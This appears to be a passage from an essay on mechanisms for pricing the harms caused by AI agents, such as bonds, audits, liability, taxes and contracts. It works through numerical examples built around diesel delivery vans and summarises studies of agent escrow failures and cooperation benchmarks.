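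In the model, N identical firms sell the same product. Each firm decides once, simultaneously with the others, what share of its tasks to automate. A task costs the wage w if a worker does it and c if AI does it, so automating it saves s = w − c. Each further task is harder to automate, with the difficulty rising at rate k. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the product, owners spend nothing on it, and displaced workers recover a share η of their lost pay. Wages don't change, and every firm can see how layoffs affect demand.

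Each automated task therefore removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)w of spending. Since the firms split total sales equally, the firm that automates the task bears only ℓ/N of this loss. Each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, whereas the owners together would earn the most if that share were (s − ℓ)/k.

In an example with seven firms, w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1. A firm that automates a task saves 0.7 and reduces spending by 0.35, but only 0.05 of that reduction comes from its own sales.

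| | Each firm decides alone | Best for all owners together |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 65% | 35% |
| Owners' gain from automation, per original job | 0.016 | 0.061 |
| Workers' income, per original job | 0.545 | 0.755 |

Both groups lose when each firm decides alone. Foreseeing the loss doesn't help, because automating 65 per cent is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do.

If every worker had an agent that negotiated severance pay of 0.2 for each automated task, firms would save less and workers would have more to spend. The gap between how much each firm automates and how much would be best for the owners together would shrink from 30 to about 21 percentage points. It would disappear only if severance replaced all the income that workers lose, which is 0.7 per task. With these numbers, that equals the firm's entire saving, so the firm wouldn't automate anything.

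The workers' agents can't otherwise close the gap because the remaining harm falls on the owners of rival firms, whose sales drop, rather than on the agents' own principals. Employees who keep their jobs at those firms earn the same wage as before, so in the model they have no claim to make either.

The firms could negotiate instead. If six of the seven agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would automate 40 per cent of their tasks, close to the best level, but the seventh would still choose 65 per cent, and any member would gain by leaving the group. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that rivals can't observe how much a firm has automated, and that automation is hard to reverse once a firm has broken the agreement. They conclude that the obstacle is incentives, so cheaper negotiation wouldn't help. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because it assumes that the firms can't make a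 binding contract. Coase's argument assumes that contracts are enforceable, and with reliable records of automation seven firms might manage one, though seven thousand probably couldn't.

The model's remedy is a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task, or 0.30 in the example, which makes each firm bear the loss it causes the others. Unlike the website's operator, a tax authority could estimate each firm's share from payroll and purchasing records. It would still have to distinguish tasks that AI took over from tasks that the firm dropped, and firms would have an incentive to report automated tasks as dropped.

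These results are theoretical, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose the parameters as illustrations. Some of the simplifications make little difference. If owners spent half of their profits on the product, for instance, the gap in the example would narrow only from 30 to 26 points. The share of lost pay that workers recover matters much more. If they all found new jobs at the same pay, the gap would vanish, and if the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little, which would justify a subsidy. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to show it.

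## How the mechanisms combine

A tax on automated tasks works only if an authority can read firms' payroll records and collect the money. Every other way of pricing harm also depends on something outside the mechanism.

| Mechanism | Reports it can keep honest | Evidence and identity it needs | Does it reach outsiders? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Facts and actions that customers can check | Genuine ratings and a name that is expensive to replace | Rarely, because customers do the rating | Cheats return under new names |
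| Bonds and warrants | Specific claims that someone can disprove | Proof of a breach and a neutral judge | Only if the claim concerns the harm | Undetected lies, and honest agents too poor to pay a deposit |
| Audits | Checkable facts | Access to the van or its records, and an owner to fine | Yes, if the auditor measures the harm | The audited firm chooses a lenient auditor |
| Liability | Facts about harm that has happened | Proof of the cause, and a defendant who can pay | Yes | Injurers escape or have no assets |
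| Self-assessed prices | The value of something the owner can sell | A known owner and a way to force the sale | Only if they own the right | One tax rate can't make every owner honest |
| Peer prediction | Experiences that people share | One report per person and mostly honest peers | Yes, if somebody asks them | Everyone gives the same false answer |
| Technical proof | Computations and stored records | Sound cryptography or trusted devices | Only if it records the harm | A valid signature on a false reading |
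| Honest agents | Anything the agent reports | Tests of the model and proof that it is the one running | Only if the agent counts their harm | Dishonest rivals are cheaper |
| Group charges | None, because a meter measures the total | A list of everyone in the group | Yes | Collusion, and careful members pay for careless ones |

### Links in a chain

A bond has no effect until a judge decides that the courier lied. The judge needs evidence, such as a sensor reading, and the reading must come from the right van on the right trip. If the penalty is a fine or damages instead of a deposit, somebody must also find the courier and make it pay.

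Suppose a sensor detects half of the diesel vans that couriers declare as electric. Half of its readings are clear enough to match to a particular declaration, the judge upholds 80 per cent of those cases, and the city collects the fine half the time. A courier who lies then pays the fine only 10 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). Since a courier can save up to 8 by lying, the fine must exceed 80 to deter lying.

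A deposit removes the problem of collection, so the chance of paying doubles to 20 per cent and a penalty just above 40 is enough. A camera that matched every reading to a declaration would help exactly as much. But if any step fails completely, no penalty is large enough. For example, a bond is useless if nobody can tell which agent sent the van.

Some mechanisms can substitute for others. A courier that has posted a bond can't escape the penalty by changing its name, so bonds reduce the need for verified identity. A sealed tracker can replace most roadside inspections, although somebody still has to inspect the tracker.

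### Lawsuits afterwards or rules in advance

A city can let households sue after a van harms them, or it can regulate vans before they set off. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, how likely they are to be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

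The courier knows its vans and what a detour costs, and the provider may know how often its agent misreads vehicle records. The city is better placed to learn how fumes affect people's health. This division of knowledge favours liability for decisions that depend on a courier's own circumstances, and regulation for dangers that only an authority can detect.

The other factors mostly favour regulation for ordinary fumes. A company set up to own a single agent may have almost no assets, and few households will sue over a harm of 0.4. A court case would also cost far more than the harm from one trip, while a sensor can check thousands of trips. But an asthma attack that costs a family 10,000 is worth suing over and rare enough for a court to examine. Shavell thinks existing law broadly follows this logic, leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating many dangers to health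 and the environment.

Regulation and liability can also work together. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), each firm knows how much harm it might do, but the regulator knows only the spread of risks across all firms. The regulator must therefore set the same standard for everyone. Liability leads firms with greater risks to take more care, but firms take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

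Suppose a courier that spends x a month on care causes an average monthly harm of r/(1 + x). Half of the couriers have an r of 4, and the other half have an r of 196. The total cost of care and harm is lowest when a courier spends √r − 1, which is 1 for the safer couriers and 13 for the riskier ones. A regulator who can't tell them apart does best by requiring every courier to spend 9, the right amount for the average r of 100. Under liability, a courier that pays for harm with probability q spends √(qr) − 1, or nothing if this is negative. The table shows the average monthly cost of care and harm per courier.

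| Chance that the courier pays for harm | Liability alone | Regulation alone | Both | Best standard when used with liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 15 | 19 | 15 | none |
| 1 in 4 | 19 | 19 | 18.5 | 1 |
| 1 in 16 | 31.25 | 19 | 19 | 9 |

When couriers pay for harm one time in four, the threat of a lawsuit makes the riskier ones spend 6 but the safer ones nothing. Requiring every courier to spend at least 1 makes the safer ones spend the right amount without affecting the others. The city can set this minimum well below 9 because liability already influences the couriers that cause most of the harm. If couriers paid only one time in 16, the riskier ones would spend only 2.5. The city would then do better to require 9 from everyone, and liability would have no further effect.

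Shavell also considers a danger that the regulator knows about but the firms don't. If a popular AI model often mistakes diesel vans for electric ones, couriers that don't know this will take too little care even if they are liable for all the harm. A testing requirement could correct this. Rules set in advance also let firms know whether the authorities will accept their conduct, a benefit that Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) discuss in *Litigation and Regulation*.

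Taxes and liability can be combined in a similar way. Shavell, in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, finds that liability should apply in full and that a tax should make up only for the lawsuits nobody brings. If households win damages of 8 after one trip in four, the courier expects to pay 2 per trip, so the tax should be 6. A tax of 8 on top of the damages would bring the expected total to 10, and couriers would take detours costing 9 to prevent harm of 8. If households never sue over ordinary fumes, the tax should be the full 8.

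### How one mechanism can weaken another

A safety standard can do damage if meeting it protects a firm from lawsuits. In the example with a standard of 1, the riskier couriers spend 6 because they might have to pay for harm. If compliance were a complete defence, they would spend only 1. Their average cost of care and harm would rise from 34 to 99, and the average for all couriers would rise from 18.5 to 51, which is worse than relying on lawsuits alone.

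Insurance can cancel a penalty in much the same way. Suppose a courier insures its bond of 81, and the insurer can't see which engine the van has. The premium is the same whether or not the courier lies, so the courier can save up to 8 by lying. An insurer could refuse to cover deliberate lies, but a courier whose agent made the declaration can blame a software error. A surety avoids this problem if it can reclaim what it pays out from the courier.

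Penalties that are each reasonable alone can also drive out honest agents when combined. Suppose inspectors catch 10 per cent of couriers' false declarations but wrongly condemn 2 per cent of true ones. Deterring a lie that saves a courier 8 then requires a penalty of about 8/(0.10 − 0.02) = 100. If the city imposes a fine of 100 and a platform also takes a bond of 100 after the same verdict, an honest courier loses an average of 4 per trip to mistaken verdicts, plus 2 from having the bond locked up. A courier with a margin of only 5 per trip before these costs leaves the market.

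With the bond alone, the honest courier keeps a margin of 1, which is enough for it to stay. But its future trade is worth 9 instead of 45, so it has less reason to protect its reputation. The city and the platform should therefore agree on one total penalty for each lie. Reducing mistaken verdicts helps more than adding another penalty.

Uncoordinated penalties also discourage confessions. Suppose a courier who makes a false declaration has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and fined 80. The expected fine is 8, so the courier will confess in exchange for a reduced penalty of 7.9. If a platform also seizes a bond of 80 from anyone who is caught or confesses, silence costs an average of 16 and confession costs 87.9, so the courier keeps quiet. To encourage confession, the platform would also have to seize less from couriers who confess.

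### Correct steps and a wrong payment

An inspector might correctly certify one van as electric, and the courier might then attach that certificate to a trip by a diesel van. If the payment software checks only that the certificate is genuine, the diesel van avoids the charge even though the inspector and the software both did what they were supposed to do.

Sun and colleagues developed a test, guarantee closure, for this kind of failure. To pass, a job must have every guarantee it needs, and each guarantee must control every later decision that depends on it. The failure is called a hole if nothing supplies the guarantee or there is no way to recover when a step fails, and a break if a later decision ignores a guarantee that exists. If there isn't enough evidence either way, the guarantee is called unestablished.

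The test covered eight versions of a simple agent job. One design paid when the client authorised payment, while the other was meant to verify the work first. Each design handled both checkable work, such as sorting a list, and work that needed judgment, with payment either on the same system or on a separate one. Each version ran under every combination of 15 conditions and seven policies, giving 840 matched runs. The conditions included evaluators that didn't respond and evidence in the wrong form.

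One of the repairs tested made the payment step check that an approval belonged to the right job. This prevented nine wrong payments in each version that had checkable work and a separate payment system. Another repair let the seller start the check, which helped when an evaluator did not respond, but 5 of 11 correct results still had no usable way to be accepted.

Even with the repairs, none of the eight versions achieved closure. Sun and colleagues assessed 68 requirements across them.

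| Result | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Guarantee preserved | 16 |
| Unestablished | 40 |
| Hole | 12 |

Eight of the holes concerned finishing the job on time. The other four concerned work that needed judgment, where an honest seller couldn't get paid if the only evaluator stayed silent. The 40 unestablished guarantees have not been shown to fail, so the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of the requirements failed.

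The ERC-8183 escrow tests showed the same kind of failure. When the evaluator alone decided, the contract paid for all 12 faulty submissions and for late work in 8 of 12 cases. Requiring an automatic check stopped all of these payments.

Good work by an agent doesn't solve this problem. In another test, eight AI models each used software tools to calculate digital fingerprints for eight documents. The tools returned the correct result all 64 times, though nine final answers were in the wrong format. Sun and colleagues corrected the format, then replaced each result with a different one. A contract that relied on the evaluator's approval paid for all 64 replacements, while a contract with an automatic check that sellers could start rejected them all.

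Fixing one failure can also expose another. Sun and colleagues ran a few staged tests of x402, a standard that lets software pay for individual web requests.

| Payment rule | Work done without payment | Payment used for the wrong item | Payment without the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Payment first | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Payment first, tied to the request | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

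Taking payment first protects the seller, but the buyer can then pay and receive nothing. These tests show that the failures are possible, but they don't measure how often they occur in real markets.

### Agents that write their own rules

Agents might be able to close some of these gaps by agreeing on binding rules themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models in four games where players earn less if they all act selfishly than if they all cooperate. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns nothing and the other earns 3. Each player therefore earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does.

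A contract can change this by requiring a player that exploits the other to pay it 2. Exploitation then earns 1 instead of 3, and a player that cooperates alone earns 2 instead of nothing, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. A mediator achieves something similar by acting for players that hand over their decision. If both do, it cooperates for them, but if only one does, it acts selfishly for that player.

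In the experiment, each agent proposed a contract or a plan for the mediator. They then voted on the proposals and played under the winning one. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. The table shows average earnings on a scale from 0 per cent, when everyone is selfish, to 100 per cent, when everyone cooperates.

| Rules of the game | Average result |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% |
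| Reputation, with the partner's full chain of past dealings | 23% |
| Reputation, with only the partner's own record | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most. Results rose to nearly 100 per cent with repeated play, mediators and contracts, but fell to 2 per cent with no mechanism. Reputation didn't suit this simulation. It was also the weakest mechanism in the main test, even though all of the mechanisms can sustain cooperation in theory. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record.

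Contracts benefited some models more than others. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, running without step-by-step reasoning, scored 114 per cent because other players' payments gave it more than full cooperation would have. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 56 per cent.

The contracts in this experiment were self-enforcing, and everyone knew the payoffs. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder problem, CT-Bench. Two agents cross a small board of coloured squares, and moving onto a square uses up a chip of the same colour. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. An agent can promise to spend chips on its partner's later moves and then break the promise.

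Six models each played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. Without contracts, agents failed to make 32 per cent of promised payments when due, and individual models ranged from 1 to 94 per cent. When the agents could negotiate contracts, they accepted them 86 per cent of the time. When they turned an agreement about particular squares into code that made the payments automatically, their combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

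The form of the contract made a large difference. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with a coded one, and 46 per cent with one in ordinary language, which another AI model interpreted during the game. Agents with ordinary-language contracts promised about as much as those with coded ones but made fewer extra deals later. They often refused a deal because they thought the contract already covered what they needed, even when it didn't.

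When only one agent needed help, coded contracts raised that agent's score by 68 per cent and did not significantly change the stronger agent's score. Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once on each board and tested no mixed pairs. The result shows that these models will often adopt binding rules, but not that they would do so with an unfamiliar or hostile partner.

A platform could instead influence which agents people choose. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz use earlier data on bargaining between 13 AI models to calculate that restricting both sides to certain Gemini models would raise their combined gains by about 11 per cent. Recommending pairs of models and rewarding users who followed the advice would raise them by about 30 per cent, with rewards worth about 10 per cent of the original gains. Both figures depend on predictions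 of how users would respond, because nobody tested the rules in a live market. Under the restriction, allowing one more Gemini model could make the combined gains lower than they would be with no restriction.

In these studies, everyone who stood to gain or lose had an agent in the game. But the courier and its customer could sign an enforceable contract to send the diesel van past houses whose residents have no agent. Better contracts between the two would make that harmful delivery more reliable. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest including affected outsiders in the model, but someone with authority over the courier must first decide that harm to those outsiders counts.

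### A design for the delivery street

A workable design could begin with a permit. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines who should decide whether an AI agent may operate a user's account on a platform. If the platform can refuse any agent, users and providers invest too little in useful agents because the platform might shut them out. If users can send any agent, providers invest too little in safety because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu propose protecting access for agents that meet a standard and letting the platform refuse the rest. Their simulations favour this approach, but the figures are only illustrative.

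The city could open the street to any courier that meets a similar standard. The courier would register its legal owner and number plates, fit a sealed tracker, keep its agent's logs and show that it could pay a penalty. Its agent would declare the engine type and route before each trip.

| Matter | Who reports | Who checks | Who pays whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine and route | The courier's agent | Tracker, roadside sensor and inspectors | The courier pays the city 8 for a diesel trip through the street, or 81 for a false declaration |
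| Ordinary fumes and noise | Households on other streets | Comparison of their answers | The city pays each household 0.4 for each diesel trip |
| Injury | The injured person | A doctor and a court, using the courier's logs | An insurer pays the victim, and the courier pays the first part of the claim |
| Inspectors' work | The inspectors | A second team that repeats a fifth of the tests | Couriers pay a levy, from which the city pays inspectors a fixed fee |
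| The delivery itself | The customer | An automatic check, or an evaluator if there is a dispute | The customer pays the courier through escrow |

The courier doesn't have to reveal what a detour would cost, because it can compare that cost with the charge on its own. The charge of 8 can go to the 20 households because answers from other streets determine the amount, so a household can't increase its own payment by exaggerating. It could if VCG's proceeds went to the people whose reports set the charge.

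Inspections can be cheap if a sensor selects the vans. The roadside sensor from the audit example wrongly flags 10 per cent of electric vans, and inspecting one flagged van in eight detects 10 per cent of false declarations. Even if one test in five wrongly identifies an electric motor as diesel, a second independent test reduces the chance of penalising an honest trip to 0.05 per cent. A penalty of 81 is enough to deter every lie. With 75 electric and 25 diesel vans a day, the tests cost about 4, while sending the diesel vans on a detour that costs 6 each makes society 50 better off. The city would still have to pay for the sensor, and couriers for their trackers.

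Requiring every courier to deposit 81 would spoil this result. If borrowing costs 2 per cent per trip, deposits for the 75 electric vans alone would cost 121.5 a day. Since the city knows who owns each van, it can bill most firms and ask for a bond only from those with too few assets to cover the bill. Promises to pay worked badly in coal mining, where firms owed billions, but 81 is a small sum for most companies that own a van.

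The charge of 8 shouldn't include rare injuries, because the courier would then pay for them twice, once through the charge and once through insurance. If a trip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an asthma attack that costs 10,000, insurance adds about 0.1 to the cost of driving through, plus the insurer's expenses. The insurer should be able to check the van's filter, and the courier should pay part of any claim so that it still has a reason to be careful.

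Before the city imposes a penalty, its software should also check that the declaration, number plate, tracker record and inspection all concern the same trip. The courier should be able to demand a second test, and the case should lapse if the city doesn't provide one in time. Without these rules, the failures that Sun and colleagues found in escrow could recur on the street.

Some harm would still be priced wrongly, because a household that simply hates noise would receive only the average payment. If many vans together make the air much worse at certain hours, the city could raise the charge at those times without working out each van's share.

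Private firms could supply the trackers, carry out the tests, provide bonds and sell the insurance. A public authority would still have to decide whether the households have a right to clean air, set the charge, connect number plates to legal owners, provide courts and keep out vans without a permit. A delivery platform could copy most of these rules for its own couriers, but it couldn't stop a courier from joining a platform without those rules and driving the same diesel van down the street.
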